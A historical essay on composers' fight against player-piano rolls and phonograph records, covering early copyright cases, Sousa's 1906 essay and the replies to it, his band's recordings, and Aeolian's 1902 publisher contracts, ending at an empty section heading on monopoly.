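# How Composers and Performers Fought Mechanical Music, from Sousa's 1906 Essay to the 1909 Copyright Act

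## The machines, composers' income and copyright before 1906

Americans of the early 1900s used the term "mechanical music" for music played by machine, either from the perforated paper rolls of player pianos or from the cylinders and disks of phonographs. The companies that made rolls and records paid most composers nothing for the tunes they used, and no court had ordered them to pay. A songwriter challenged this practice in court as early as 1883, and music publishers later did the same. In 1906 composers took the complaint to Congress, where the bandleader and march composer John Philip Sousa became their best-known spokesman. The resulting Copyright Act of 1909 entitled the owner of a song's copyright to two cents for each roll or record of it. The Act gave no rights to the singers and players who performed on the records.

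### Rolls and records

Early player pianos were separate cabinets that the owner pushed up to the keyboard of an ordinary piano. The most popular was the Pianola, which Edwin Votey patented in 1900 and the Aeolian Company of New York produced. Con Díaz's *Encoding Music* (2020) explains that it had a row of wooden fingers that rested above the piano's keys. As the user pumped two pedals, a paper roll slid across the tracker bar, which had a line of small openings. The paper kept the openings sealed. When a hole in the paper reached an opening, air entered the duct behind it and worked a pneumatic device that pushed a finger down on its key. The hole's position across the width of the paper determined the note, and its length determined how long the note sounded. Later models had the same mechanism inside the piano.

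The user still controlled the tempo by pedalling faster or slower and the expression by using levers, guided on some rolls by printed marks for speed and loudness. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court's ruling on piano rolls, Justice William Day wrote that the success of a performance depended largely on the operator's skill and experience.

Day also described how manufacturers made the rolls. They could usually start from a printed score. Using a ruler and a graduated scale, an arranger marked the position and size of each hole on a sheet of paper, and a second worker cut the holes by hand. After corrections, this sheet became "the original". A worker passed ink rollers over it to stencil a pattern, from which the factory cut a master, and a perforating machine then copied the master. A manufacturer could also work from a competitor's finished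 roll. In the remaining method, someone played a piano fitted with a recording device, which produced a perforated matrix.

Phonographs, graphophones and gramophones, then known collectively as talking machines, worked differently. A roll cut from a score holds instructions for notes that nobody need ever have played. A record holds the sound of a particular performance, which the recording apparatus has traced in wax and a needle in the groove turns back into sound. Its maker therefore had to find a singer or a band as well as a song. Rolls and records also looked different, which came to matter in court. Paul (2024), in *Punched Holes*, points out that the perforations on a roll bring ordinary musical notation to mind, while the marks on a cylinder or disk look nothing like notes on a page.

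### The size of the trade

According to evidence Day cited, Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player instruments in use in 1902, and manufacturers made 1 million to 1.5 million rolls in the country that year, or about 13 to 21 new rolls per instrument. Rolls had cost two to three dollars, but Paul reports that by 1905 the price had fallen to roughly that of sheet music, between forty cents and a dollar.

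The best figures for talking machines come from the census of manufactures. The values below, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Musical Instruments and Materials*, are for goods leaving American factories. The last row, from the Bureau's figures for piano and organ makers, shows roughly how large the older home music business still was.

| Value of products | 1899 | 1904 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete talking machines | $1.24 million | $2.97 million | $5.41 million |
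| Records and blanks | $0.54 million | $4.68 million | $5.01 million |
| Piano and organ industry | $41.0 million | $66.1 million | $89.8 million |

Counts of records are scarcer. Hopkins and Bond, in *Phonographs And Talking Machines*, give 151,403 machines and 2,763,277 records for 1900. Their total value for the industry's output matches the 1899 census to the dollar, so the numbers probably come from the same survey. For 1909, *Growth of the Talking Machine Industry* (1911), in the trade paper The Talking Machine World, reported 344,681 machines and 27,183,959 records and blanks, close to ten times as many records as a decade earlier. The census collected no quantities in 1904, but records were worth about nineteen cents each at the factory in 1899 and eighteen in 1909. If the value was similar in 1904, the industry was already making about 25 million records a year by then, and most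 of the growth came before composers went to Congress.

### What a composer earned

Composers earned their income from printed music. Sousa testified in June 1906 that publishers usually paid either "a sum outright or a royalty on sales" (House and Senate Committees on Patents, *Arguments before the Committee on Patents of the House of Representatives*, 1906). A composer who took the lump sum kept it even if the song didn't sell, but got nothing more if it became a hit. A composer who took a royalty earned more only as the publisher sold more copies.

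A composer who received royalties could still earn nothing on many of the copies sold. Adam Geibel, a blind composer whose songs later figured in the Supreme Court case, wrote "Kentucky Babe" for the White-Smith Music Publishing Company of Boston. Paul finds from the company's accounts that it paid Geibel royalties on 51,335 copies. It also sold some 30,000 copies of arrangements for vocal quartet, but owed him nothing on these because his contract did not cover them. The quartet version of a companion song, "Little Cotton Dolly", sold 13,800 copies, against 7,739 for the other versions, so Geibel earned a royalty on little more than a third of the total. Composers and publishers would later campaign together against the roll and record companies, but even where no machine was involved, a publisher could profit from sales that earned the composer nothing.

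The New York publishers known as Tin Pan Alley issued as many songs as they could, lost money on most of them, and relied on a few hits to pay for the rest, as Con Díaz recounts. For a song to become a hit, people had to hear it and then want to play it at home. Harry Henn, a law professor whose study of the music license appears in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), described sheet music as the medium through which households of the 1870s enjoyed new songs. Concerts and stage shows helped create demand, and publishers put photographs of celebrity performers on sheet music covers. Stage composers, in turn, let publishers issue piano versions of their operettas partly as advertising, since a family that knew the songs was more likely to buy tickets, as Warfield (2009) notes in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*.

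Many publishers at first saw the player piano the same way. Their sheet-music sales were rising, and they expected player pianos in public places to make songs popular and so increase sales further. Some even asked manufacturers to cut rolls of their songs without asking for royalties, according to Con Díaz. This was a reasonable risk for a firm that owned the printed edition, but a composer who had sold a song outright would earn nothing from the extra sales.

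Sousa complained to the committees that a record or roll company would "take one copy of a copyrighted piece of music" and make from it a thousand or more disks, cylinders or rolls. The composer might earn a royalty on the sale of that one copy. An arranger then cut a master, or a band played the piece into a recording machine, and the factory could keep producing for as long as customers kept buying. Sousa testified that he would have had no complaint if the companies had bought one copy and sold only that copy. Whether they could lawfully do more depended on what the word "copy" meant.

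### What copyright covered

Copyright in the United States rests on a clause of the Constitution that allows Congress to grant authors and inventors, for a limited time, "the exclusive right to their respective writings and discoveries". The word "writings" complicated copyright for music on rolls and records, since it was far from obvious that a strip of punched paper or a wax cylinder was a writing.

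In *Kennedy et al. v. McTammany*, a Massachusetts case of 1888, Judge Colt defined copyright as the owner's exclusive right "to multiply and to dispose of copies of an intellectual production". The owner, whom the statutes call the proprietor, might be the author or someone to whom the author had transferred the right. In popular music it was often the publisher, the firm that printed and sold the work. White-Smith, for example, held the copyright in Geibel's two songs. Courts leaned on an old English definition of "copy", under which a copy comes so near the original that everyone seeing it receives the idea the original created. In 1908 Day preferred a narrower definition, "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", which likewise assumes that a person will read the copy.

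Congress had protected musical compositions since 1831. By the turn of the century the governing text was section 4952 of the Revised Statutes, which gave the proprietor "the sole liberty of printing, reprinting, publishing, completing, copying, executing, finishing, and vending" the work (quoted in *Barnes v. Miner*, Circuit Court, S.D. New York, 1903). Protection could last forty-two years. To secure it, the proprietor had to deliver two copies to the Library of Congress and print a copyright notice on every edition. An infringer forfeited the offending sheets and owed a dollar for each one found in the infringer's possession, a penalty that seems hard to apply to a wax cylinder.

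Public performance was a separate grievance for composers for most of the century. Playwrights had a statutory right to control performances of their work, but composers did not. Under the common law, the rules judges had developed without a statute, a composer could control performances of a work only until it was published. Warfield describes how this affected the English operetta writers W. S. Gilbert and Arthur Sullivan. American companies freely staged *H.M.S. Pinafore* from the published piano score, with new orchestrations. For *The Pirates of Penzance*, which opened in New York at the end of 1879, the pair published no score, and lawyers pursued anyone who staged it without permission. These precautions mostly worked, but without a score to play at home, the public never took to *Pirates* as it had to *Pinafore*.

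In January 1897, Congress extended the penalty for unauthorized public performance of plays to musical compositions. From then on, a song's copyright owner had rights over both copies and public performances. Playing a roll at home was not a public performance, so it infringed nothing unless the roll itself was a copy. Playing one for a paying audience was a public performance. Day left open whether a manufacturer who sold rolls for public use might share the blame if the performance was unlicensed.

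### Two early defeats

*Kennedy v. McTammany* was the first American case on whether a music roll is a copy, according to Mostly IP History's *Case Files from the Archives; Vol 2* (2016). The case concerned the organette, a small reed instrument that also played from perforated paper and was often worked by hand. William Kennedy, a Brooklyn songwriter known professionally as Harry Kennedy, had copyrighted a sentimental song called "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone" in 1880. John McTammany, who called himself the inventor of the player piano, made organette rolls of it without permission. Kennedy and a Boston roll maker, the Automatic Music Paper Company, sued him in 1883.

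Kennedy's side argued that a perforated strip was simply another musical notation, like others musicians already used. The tonic sol-fa system wrote tunes in syllables instead of on a staff, and blind musicians read raised notation by touch, yet a version of a song in either could replace the printed sheet. McTammany's lawyer answered that the strip had no clef, sharps, flats, bars or marks of expression, and that it was part of an instrument and therefore, as a mechanical device, belonged to patent law.

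Colt decided for McTammany in January 1888. He accepted that some people might learn to read the strips with study and practice, but nobody made or sold them for that purpose. Sol-fa and raised notation were meant to replace printed music, whereas the strips were meant to go into an organette, where they formed "part of a machine", much like the barrel of a hand organ. Colt added that "the case would be different" if the makers had designed the strips as a new notation. His test was the object's purpose, and the amount of Kennedy's music it contained hardly mattered. Colt also held that strips and sheet music did not "occupy the same field". This second holding was more doubtful, since a household with an organette could hear the song without buying the sheet music, though publishers who welcomed rolls as advertising might well have agreed with him.

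Kennedy appealed, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1892 without considering the merits. Day later recalled that it was dismissed because the appellants had failed to print the record.

Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) points to papers in the court file showing that the Automatic Music Paper Company had paid Kennedy a license fee in 1882 and stated on its roll that it used the song with permission. Con Díaz finds that the company bought such licenses regularly, although no American court had ruled that a roll maker owed a composer anything. The company's reasons remain unclear. Mostly IP History suggests that its managers may have felt a moral duty, believed the law required payment, or hoped to establish a right that would shut out competitors once the company held the licenses.

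The license was exclusive, as Leo points out in *Disputed Work*, and the claim against McTammany rested on that exclusivity. A company that only wanted to treat a songwriter fairly had no need to stop others from doing the same, so commercial advantage looks like at least part of the motive. Still, a cautious firm might have paid for both exclusivity and legal safety, and the surviving papers do not establish the company's motive.

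Sources also disagree about whether the practice continued. The company merged with another in the later 1880s to form the business that became Aeolian. Mostly IP History holds that Aeolian went on paying songwriters, while Con Díaz writes that it usually did not. Con Díaz's account is more consistent with the testimony of 1906, when the composer Victor Herbert told the House and Senate Committees on Patents that hundreds of fellow composers whose names appeared in the advertisements of roll and record companies had never received a cent.

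*Stern v. Rosey* (1901) concerned talking-machine records. The music publishers Joseph W. Stern and Edward B. Marks accused George Rosey of selling wax cylinders of two of their songs, "Take Back Your Gold" and "Whisper Your Mother's Name". They argued that composers had a common-law property in their music apart from any statute, and that recording a song was a way of copying or publishing it. Justice Shepard, writing for the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, rejected both arguments. On the first, he followed the Supreme Court, which had held that the copyright act alone determined an author's rights in a published work. On the second, he replied that the ordinary meaning of copying and publishing did not cover recording. The marks on a cylinder conveyed nothing "to the eye of even an expert musician", and in this respect it resembled the metal cylinder of a music box, which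 nobody had ever treated as an infringement.

Shepard then compared the record maker to a person who buys a piece of sheet music and "proceeds to perform it continually in public" for profit. This was a strange comparison in 1901, because Congress had forbidden such performances in an 1897 amendment, which the opinion does not mention. The analogy might have led the court to ask whether the publishers had a remedy under that amendment. The court relied instead on Colt's ruling and on *Boosey v. Whight*, a recent English decision in favor of a seller of perforated rolls. When White-Smith sued the Apollo Company over rolls of Geibel's songs in 1902, every reported decision on the question was against it.

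## Sousa's essay "The Menace of Mechanical Music"

Three months after he testified in Washington, Sousa (1906) made his case to the readers of Appleton's Magazine in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. He complained that machines were going to damage American music and that the companies that made rolls and records were using composers' work without paying for it. Sousa thought "fair play to music and fair play to musicians" so naturally connected that he could discuss them together, but they are separate claims. Composers could have a just grievance even if the machines only helped music, and paying them would not necessarily keep children at the piano.

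Most of Sousa's essay is about music, and the full complaint about copyright comes only in the final third. Sager (2020), in *Sousa and the Talking Machine*, finds there the concern that drove Sousa. But Sousa hardly concealed it, admitting on the first page that personal interest partly swayed him and giving the infringement of composers' moral rights as a second reason for writing.

### The harm to music

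Sousa began by describing the history of music as a long struggle to express feeling, from Palestrina and Luther to Wagner. He thought the new machines would undo this by handing music over to cogs and cylinders, and wrote that their music resembled real art about as closely as a marble statue of Eve resembled her living daughters. He also argued that students learn only from a living example, and he could not imagine a phonograph inspiring a future Mozart to acquire technique. He gave no evidence for this, and companies with famous singers in their catalogs could easily dispute it. His complaint that a machine repeats itself "without variation" also fits a record better than a piano roll, since the person pedalling a player piano controlled its speed.

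Sousa's argument about households started from the claim that working-class Americans owned more pianos, violins, guitars, mandolins and banjos than all the rest of the world. These instruments gave teachers employment, and the teachers gave children a love of music. He predicted that once machines let families have music without practicing, children would lose interest in practice, parents would stop buying the cheaper instruments, and teachers would run out of pupils. Eventually "the amateur disappears entirely", and only the machine and the professional remain. Rivalry between neighbors would speed this up. A family that once sent for a teacher because the child across the way had started lessons would now buy a player piano because the neighbors had one.

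Sousa said that people were already buying fewer of the cheaper instruments, but he offered no sales figures. The output of piano and organ makers grew by more than half between 1899 and 1904, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. However, that total leaves out banjos and guitars, and some families may have bought a piano in order to put a Pianola in front of it. The other steps he described were predictions, which depend on the assumption that people who listened to a machine would otherwise have played. Sousa weakened that assumption by conceding that the best machines gave some pleasure to families who lacked the time or inclination to learn, and who therefore had no practice to give up.

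As evidence that the decline was real, Sousa cited a recent article in the London weekly The Spectator. *The Decline of Domestic Music* (1906) did say that the gramophone and the automatic piano threatened "the extinction of all amateur performers", but it also blamed hockey, golf and the other sports that girls now played at school, as well as motoring, the growing number of concerts, and a rising standard of professional training that made half-taught amateurs less welcome. Sousa mentioned the sports but decided that they mattered little in America. He left out the article's opinion that the change was mostly good, because lessons had wasted years of unmusical girls' time and their decline had removed much "futile and irksome drudgery".

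Sousa then described a fully mechanized country, mostly for laughs. Mothers put infants to sleep by machine, and the "national throat" weakens. Salesmen of "canned music" follow the sportsman into the north woods, where their disks are as out of place as "canned salmon by a trout brook". A regiment marches to war behind a huge phonograph on a 100-horsepower automobile, playing pieces that include Sousa's own "The Stars and Stripes Forever". In a more serious scene, he recalled that the fiddler and guitarist at a country dance had to rest now and then, which gave people a chance to talk. A machine never needs to stop, so the dancers lose those conversations.

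Musicology Now, a platform of the American Musicological Society, describes the essay's illustrations as showing phonograph horns and player mechanisms that look ready to gobble up the reader. It connects them with a common anxiety of the period about machines and labor. Sousa's description of music teachers left "without field or calling" reflects the same anxiety, which was older than his essay. In 1898, Gates warned readers of the magazine The Etude in *Mechanical Musical Instruments* that cheap automatic instruments might reduce the profession's income. A father tired of hearing his daughter practice three hours a day and paying for her lessons could buy a machine and enjoy more rhythmic playing.

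### The claim for composers

Sousa called the copyright complaint "a detail of personal interest". Companies copied the year's most popular waltz or march onto cylinders, disks and rolls and sold it across the country "without a penny of remuneration" to its composer. The copyright bill then before Congress prompted the article. Its paragraph (g) would have given composers full control over devices that reproduced their music to the ear. The House and Senate Committees on Patents had held joint hearings on the bill in June, and Sousa told his readers about an inventor there who claimed a constitutional right to use Sousa's compositions without paying, yet expected patents to protect his own machine.

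A federal appeals court had just ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music. The judges added that the playing machine was what took the author's property and published it. Sousa asked whether the machine was a free agent that went about "to seek whom it may devour". He argued that if it published his music, its owner should be held responsible.

He also wanted a different test of copying. American judges had asked whether a person could read the roll or the cylinder. Sousa quoted an English judge, Abinger, who had asked whether a listener could still recognize the tune after someone had turned it into a dance or arranged it for another instrument. By that test, a roll or record of a song was a copy whether or not anyone could read it. Sousa argued that printed notes were only one way of recording a musical thought, and that the Constitution's word "writings" was broad enough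 to cover the others.

Sousa argues in the first half of the essay that machines miss everything that matters in music, and in the second that they take the whole of the composer's property. These claims are in tension, but both can be true because a composition is distinct from its performance, and a lifeless rendering of a march is still that march. Still, a reader whom Sousa had persuaded that machine music was scarcely music might have wondered what the companies had stolen.

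Sousa ended the essay with threats. He was not sure his name would appear so often in the companies' catalogs if the courts ever gave him absolute control of his compositions. If composers continued to go unrewarded, they might lose the incentive to write, or stop publishing and keep their works in manuscript. He asked what would then become of the machines.

Withholding publication had worked for Gilbert and Sullivan with *The Pirates of Penzance*, though at a cost. Sousa would have given up a great deal of income. Warfield reports that a single march of 1893, "The Liberty Bell", earned him some $40,000 under the improved publishing terms his manager had obtained. It is also harder to believe that composers were about to stop writing when one could earn so much while roll and record companies paid him nothing. The Talking Machine World (1906) responded "My, my, how sad!" to the prospect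 of composers laying down their pens.

### Why Sousa wrote it

Warfield's explanation starts with the fact that the amateur musicians whose disappearance Sousa predicted were his customers. His publishers issued "The Stars and Stripes Forever" for two, four or six hands at the piano, and for zither, mandolin, guitar and banjo in various combinations. The band editions of his marches included redundant parts so that amateur groups of almost any size could play them. A family that had learned a march at home might buy tickets to hear Sousa conduct it, and someone who left the concert whistling another march might buy the sheet music. Sousa profited either way, but only as long as his audience could play, because someone who merely listened to a record had no use for a score.

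Sousa had earlier been on the other side of disputes over composers' rights. In 1879 he orchestrated and conducted *H.M.S. Pinafore* for a Philadelphia company of church singers, one of the many American productions that paid Arthur Sullivan no royalties. Four years later he orchestrated *Iolanthe* for the manager Charles Ford, and when the owners of the American rights sued, a Maryland court let Ford continue. Warfield thinks this experience taught Sousa that people who liked a tune would not support measures that made it more expensive just because the composer had a legal or moral case.

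When Sousa arrived in London in 1903, street sellers were offering pirated editions of his marches, and he complained in a letter to The Times. Musical piracy was only a civil offense in Britain, so a publisher had to bring an expensive suit that might end in a small fine. The police could not force their way into a known warehouse if the door was locked. By 1905 publishers were lobbying for stricter penalties, but James Caldwell, a member of Parliament, had blocked their bill. William Boosey, who managed the Chappell publishing company and led the campaign, asked the visiting Sousa for two letters, "one dignified and the other satirical".

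Sousa gave him three articles. In The Times he appealed to the national honor and reported that pirates were selling his latest march on the street within days of publication, for less than his own publishers paid to print it. In the Daily Telegraph he announced that he had canceled a London production of his operetta *The Bride Elect*, and pointed out that this would affect some 300 people, including singers, stagehands, costumiers and printers. In the Daily Mail he satirized the pirate as a philanthropist who had come to save the "tune-starved masses". Press comment was almost entirely favorable, and in 1906 Parliament made possessing pirated music punishable by prison.

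Warfield sees the Appleton's article as the same method used in America, and the resemblance is close. In the Telegraph Sousa had presented a composer's loss as a loss to stagehands and printers, and in Appleton's as a loss to teachers and children. But his position in America was weaker. The British pirates were breaking an existing law, whereas American roll and record makers had won every reported case. Sousa had to make the public want a new right, and the newspapers that commented on his testimony in June had given him little encouragement.

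In December 1906 Sousa published two more pieces, this time separating his legal argument from his warnings about musical life. "My Contention", in the Christmas issue of The Music Trades, was purely legal and ethical. He argued that the Constitution's protection of writings must cover the ideas and thoughts in them, and called this "the sum and substance of all my claim". He left out his earlier warning about vanishing amateurs. "The Year in Music", which appeared in Town Topics on December 6, the day before the congressional hearings resumed, left out the law. In it, Sousa posed as a columnist reviewing a year in which recordings have taken over. Graduates of the new talking-machine conservatories cannot tell "a barcarole from a boiler explosion", and the columnist welcomes the end of musical instruments because each one wastes an entire man.

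Warfield allows that Sousa may have been sincere about amateurs, but considers his main motive financial. Sousa's later remarks support this view. Around the time he met Thomas Edison in 1923, when the law already entitled composers to a royalty, he said Edison's invention had done more for good musical taste than anything else, and he did not mention amateurs. But Sousa may have changed his mind in the seventeen years after the essay, and his business had given him good reason to mean what he wrote in 1906.

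### The replies

Paul Cromelin, vice-president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, answered in the November issue of Appleton's. His letter, reprinted in The Talking Machine World as *Cromelin Replies to Sousa* (1906), began with other machines that had frightened people. He wrote that angry workers had stoned the inventor of the cotton gin, yet the country now produced about ten million bales a year. Critics had expected the sewing machine to ruin seamstresses, he argued, but twenty women now earned good wages with it for every one who had once scraped by with a needle. This argument answers Sousa better on teachers than on amateurs. Amateurs played for pleasure, and no increase in the output of music would make up for it if they stopped.

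Cromelin was stronger on taste, because he asked what families had been listening to before. The average amateur, he said, played one instrument, not very well, and knew a handful of easy pieces. A graphophone brought the same household singers, bands and soloists, including some of the best alive. He would welcome it if the machine also abolished "the horrors of scales and exercises", but he denied that it would stop anyone with talent. He argued that nobody who could sing would let a machine do it for him, and that a gifted person with little money, living in a remote place, could now study a great artist's phrasing by replaying the record. He ended with a benefit Sousa had not considered, which was that recordings preserved voices after death. Jenny Lind's voice was lost, but the tenor Tamagno, who had also died, could still be heard in thousands of homes.

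Sousa had compared the machine with a home where a daughter practiced and a teacher called, but Cromelin compared it with homes where someone played badly or nobody played at all, and there were surely plenty of both. His idea of the record as a singing teacher also had some basis. On the same page as *Educates the People* (1906), The Talking Machine World reported that the producer Charles Frohman had sent a record of Hattie Williams singing "My Irish Rosie" to London as a model for Edna May, who was to sing it there. May was a professional, so her case shows that a record could teach, but not how many ordinary listeners would use one that way. On whether composers deserved payment, Cromelin said only that people who oppose new machines usually have a selfish motive.

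In the same issue, the inventor Nelson Genung suggested that improved player pianos might one day make possible an instrument with seventy-six keys to the octave, which could play a true diatonic scale. An ordinary piano has twelve, and its tuning is a compromise. Sousa had treated the machine as a poor substitute for a player, but Genung was describing music that needed a machine, because no pianist could manage seventy-six keys to the octave by hand and a paper roll could. This was a good answer to the claim that machines could only impoverish music, though it had little to do with how people used them at home in 1906.

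Edison thought Sousa was hurting himself. In an interview printed in The Edison Phonograph Monthly, he argued that records carried Sousa's pieces all over the world and so increased sales of his music. He denied that piano playing would decline, and said that for every person who got a piano, 1,500 got talking machines. That ratio cannot have been right, because American factories in 1904 made about twenty-two times as much in pianos and organs, by value, as in complete talking machines. Even if a machine cost only a twentieth as much as a piano, the numbers sold would have been about equal. But Edison was right that many people who loved music could not afford a piano, and Sousa hardly accounted for them in his causal argument.

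Some newspapers had made similar points in June, in response to Sousa's testimony. The San Francisco Chronicle predicted that the talking machine would advertise his band and "make people anxious to hear the real thing". Another paper described children gathering around the graphophone to learn new songs, with the machine replacing a vocal instructor. The advertising argument was awkward for Sousa because his own business relied on people paying for more of a march after hearing it. They might well buy a concert ticket, but whether they would buy the sheet music depended on whether they still played, which was in dispute.

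The trade press was harsher. The Talking Machine World's *John Philip Sousa Still Alarmed* (1906) accused him of "narrowness of vision" and of ignoring how machines were acquainting people everywhere with good music. Yet the paper's own columns suggest that he was winning some of the argument. In October The Talking Machine World (1906) quoted a New York editorial that called the phonograph "a piece of soulless mechanism", and guessed that its author had been reading Sousa. In November the editors, who had no reason to exaggerate his support, complained that daily papers throughout the country had printed "a good deal of trash" about his article. They reprinted one exception, an editorial from St. Joseph, Missouri, whose writer argued that the good or evil of a phonograph depended on its owner, and that even trashy records were no worse than hearing their owner torture a mouth organ.

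Critics also noticed that Sousa's remedy would not prevent the harm he described. He predicted the end of amateur music, but one newspaper pointed out that the measure he supported would not abolish the phonograph and would only require its makers to pay a royalty. A royalty would not help a teacher who had lost her pupils, but it would compensate composers for lost sheet music sales, as one would expect if Warfield is right about Sousa's motives.

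The newspaper slightly understated what Sousa was asking for. Paragraph (g) would have let a composer refuse permission altogether, and Sousa had hinted that he might. But the clause covered only works published and copyrighted after the new law took effect. The companies could have gone on selling everything older, including every Sousa march then in print, so families would still have had plenty of music they could play without practicing.

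### Sousa's own recordings

At the June hearings, S. T. Cameron of the American Graphophone Company accused Sousa of hypocrisy. Cameron said Sousa's band was under contract to play into the machines he condemned, and did it "for the almighty dollar". Sousa's dealings with the phonograph business went back at least to 1890, when he led the United States Marine Band. That year he told a Boston reporter that phonograph men used to set up their machines at rehearsals, and that he stopped this when he found them advertising the band's name. The company then agreed to pay each player a dollar an hour, and Sousa was "not complaining much now". Wald notes in *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"* that Columbia's first catalog, published in 1890, included fifty Marine Band cylinders, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that more than 400 titles were on sale by 1897. The civilian band Sousa formed in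 1892 was in even greater demand, and Warfield puts its total recordings at about 1,770.

Cromelin added that Sousa used to send Columbia advance scores of his marches so that the records would be out before the sheet music. If so, Sousa himself had once believed in records as advertising. Sousa explained that in the early days he had regarded the talking machine "purely as a toy".

Sousa's main defense was that he took no personal part. He said that the companies made their arrangements with the band's management and chose the music, and that he had never set foot in the gramophone company's office. The surviving evidence supports him on the narrow point of his personal involvement. The Discography of American Historical Recordings' *Victor matrix B-311*, an entry for a Sousa's Band record of 1903 and 1904, lists Arthur Pryor as conductor of one take and Clarke of two others. Warfield finds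 only three sessions at which Sousa conducted his band, all of them after the 1906 hearings.

Sager counts five sessions and eight issued sides. The counts probably differ partly because of which bands they include. The record label Delos lists six sides that Sousa conducted with his own band, apart from a radio broadcast, and the Discography of American Historical Recordings' *Philadelphia Rapid Transit Company Band* adds two that he made with that company's musicians on September 4, 1926. Together these give Sager's eight sides and account for one of the two extra sessions. By any of these counts, Sousa was absent from nearly all the records that carried his name. A 1919 letter that Sager quotes shows that when Sousa's band was on tour or not working, Victor could record its own house musicians and label the result "Sousa's Band".

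Sousa's absence from the studio was a weak defense. He admitted that he directed the band, and his name was a large part of what the companies were paying for. But the charge applies to only one of his two claims, that records were destroying amateur music. If they were, he had been helping to destroy it since 1890, whoever conducted the recordings. The charge does not affect his claim for composers. The companies paid musicians to perform but paid nothing for the composition, so a man who did both jobs could accept the first payment while demanding the second.

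Sager also rejects the "two-faced" reading and argues that Sousa's attitude was consistent. But most of the evidence for Sousa's respect for the industry is his friendly correspondence with Calvin Child of Victor from 1918 to 1922. By then composers had their royalty and Sousa had a contract with Victor, so the letters are weak evidence of how he felt in 1906.

### Later readings

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig is the essay's best-known modern admirer. In *Remix*, Lessig (2008) explains Sousa's fear with terms from computer files, which a user may be allowed to read and change or only to read. Sousa remembered a "read/write" culture, in which ordinary people sang and played songs as well as listening to them. He feared a "read-only" culture, in which they would only consume what professionals made. Lessig compares him to Thomas Jefferson, who valued the small farmer for the habits that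 farming taught, and thinks it hard to deny that Sousa was right about the twentieth century. He also credits Sousa with knowing where copyright should stop. When a congressman asked at the June hearings whether the law already forbade young people to sing together in the street, Sousa replied that he had never heard of such a thing.

Parts of this reading fit the essay badly. Lessig writes that Sousa was not worried about a decline in the quality of music, but on the first page of the article Sousa foresaw "a marked deterioration in American music and musical taste". Lessig's larger purpose is to defend people who make new works out of existing ones. Sousa is an odd ally for that, because he quoted with approval English rulings that treated an adapted tune as piracy if the ear could still recognize it. Geelhoed (2009) raises a related objection, that the amateur world Lessig praises depended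 on a music-publishing industry determined to control its sheet music. Sousa was happy for amateurs to sing as they liked once they had bought the song. Lessig acknowledges that Sousa was a copyright extremist for his time.

Lessig reads the essay as a theory of culture, while Warfield reads it as a campaign document by an experienced businessman. Warfield's reading explains more of the essay, including Sousa's early admission of self-interest, as well as its publication between two rounds of hearings. It also explains why "My Contention" could leave out amateur musicians entirely.

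Mark Katz is more interested in how widely people shared the fear. In *Capturing Sound* (2004), which Warfield quotes, he places Sousa in a "sizeable minority" troubled by the new technology. In *The Amateur in the Age of Mechanical Music*, Katz (2012) evaluates early concerns about the amateur's fate as claims about musical life, drawing mostly on American examples. His approach is a useful corrective to reading Sousa's essay only as lobbying. Neither Gates, who worried about teachers' incomes in 1898, nor the Spectator's writer, who saw amateurs threatened with extinction eleven days before Sousa testified, was asking a legislature for a royalty.

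## The Aeolian contracts and the Supreme Court's piano-roll case

When the makers of player pianos came to Washington in June 1906, their main target was the Aeolian Company, the maker of the Pianola. They spent little time on Sousa's fears for amateur music or his demand for payment, and John O'Connell, a lawyer for ten New York manufacturers, told the House and Senate Committees on Patents that he had no particular quarrel with Sousa or Victor Herbert. He objected to contracts Aeolian had signed in 1902 with many of the country's leading music publishers for the exclusive right to make rolls of their songs, a right that did not exist at the time. O'Connell argued that if a court or Congress created one, most composers would gain nothing and Aeolian would take over the roll business.

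### What the publishers signed

O'Connell put into the record two agreements that Aeolian had made with the Clayton F. Summy Company of Chicago, both dated April 30, 1902. H. N. Low, who spoke for roll manufacturers, added a nearly identical pair with the Chicago Music Company. Votey, the Pianola's inventor, signed all four for Aeolian.

In the first agreement of each pair, the publisher sold Aeolian the exclusive right to make rolls of every composition whose copyright it owned or might later acquire. Aeolian would pay a royalty of 10 percent of the list price of the printed music, up to 50 cents a roll. This was less than Paul's description of 10 percent on every roll sold might suggest, because sheet music was much cheaper than rolls in 1902. If list prices ran from about forty cents to a dollar, the publisher would have received four to ten cents on a roll that cost the customer two or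 three dollars. The agreement did not require the publisher to share this with the composer, but the publisher had to protect Aeolian, as far as reasonably possible, against claims by any "third person", which could well have meant composers.

The second agreement postponed the payments. Aeolian would owe nothing until "the court of last resort" had decided a suit against some other maker or user of rolls, and then only if the court held that copyright covered the rolls. Even then, it would owe nothing for the period before the decision. In exchange, Aeolian promised to pay for the suit. The agreements would take effect only when Aeolian notified the publisher that enough other copyright owners had signed. On May 5, five days after the date on the contracts, it told the Chicago Music Company that they had.

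Under the contracts, Aeolian could have held exclusive rights in some songs as late as seventy-seven years after its first royalty payment, which it would not make until it had won in court. Its right to add new songs would end thirty-five years after that payment. But it would keep its license on every song the publisher had acquired by then until the copyright expired, and under the existing law a copyright could last another forty-two years.

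In a 1909 report quoted in Henn's study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, the House Committee on Patents found that Aeolian had signed more than eighty of the leading publishing houses. The Music Publishers' Association listed only about fifty member firms in 1905 and 1906, so Aeolian had probably recruited well beyond the association.

The House committee also reported that "another set of contracts" followed, which depended on Congress passing a law that created the right. It did not say when they were made or how many publishers signed. Aeolian or the publishers may have wanted a second set because the first promised royalties only after a win in court. If Aeolian lost and Congress then created the right, a publisher might have given away its roll rights for a payment that would never fall due. Henn notes that witnesses in 1906 disagreed about whether the first contracts would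 survive a defeat in the Supreme Court. New contracts would have settled the matter.

Publishers had good reason to accept these terms. According to Paul, members of their association had talked for several years about suing roll manufacturers, but none did until a representative of Aeolian offered the company's support. William B. Tremaine, Aeolian's president, said publicly that his company would gladly pay composers and publishers if its competitors did the same. He did not mention that if the publishers won, his contracts would leave those competitors with no right to make the rolls.

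### The charge of monopoly

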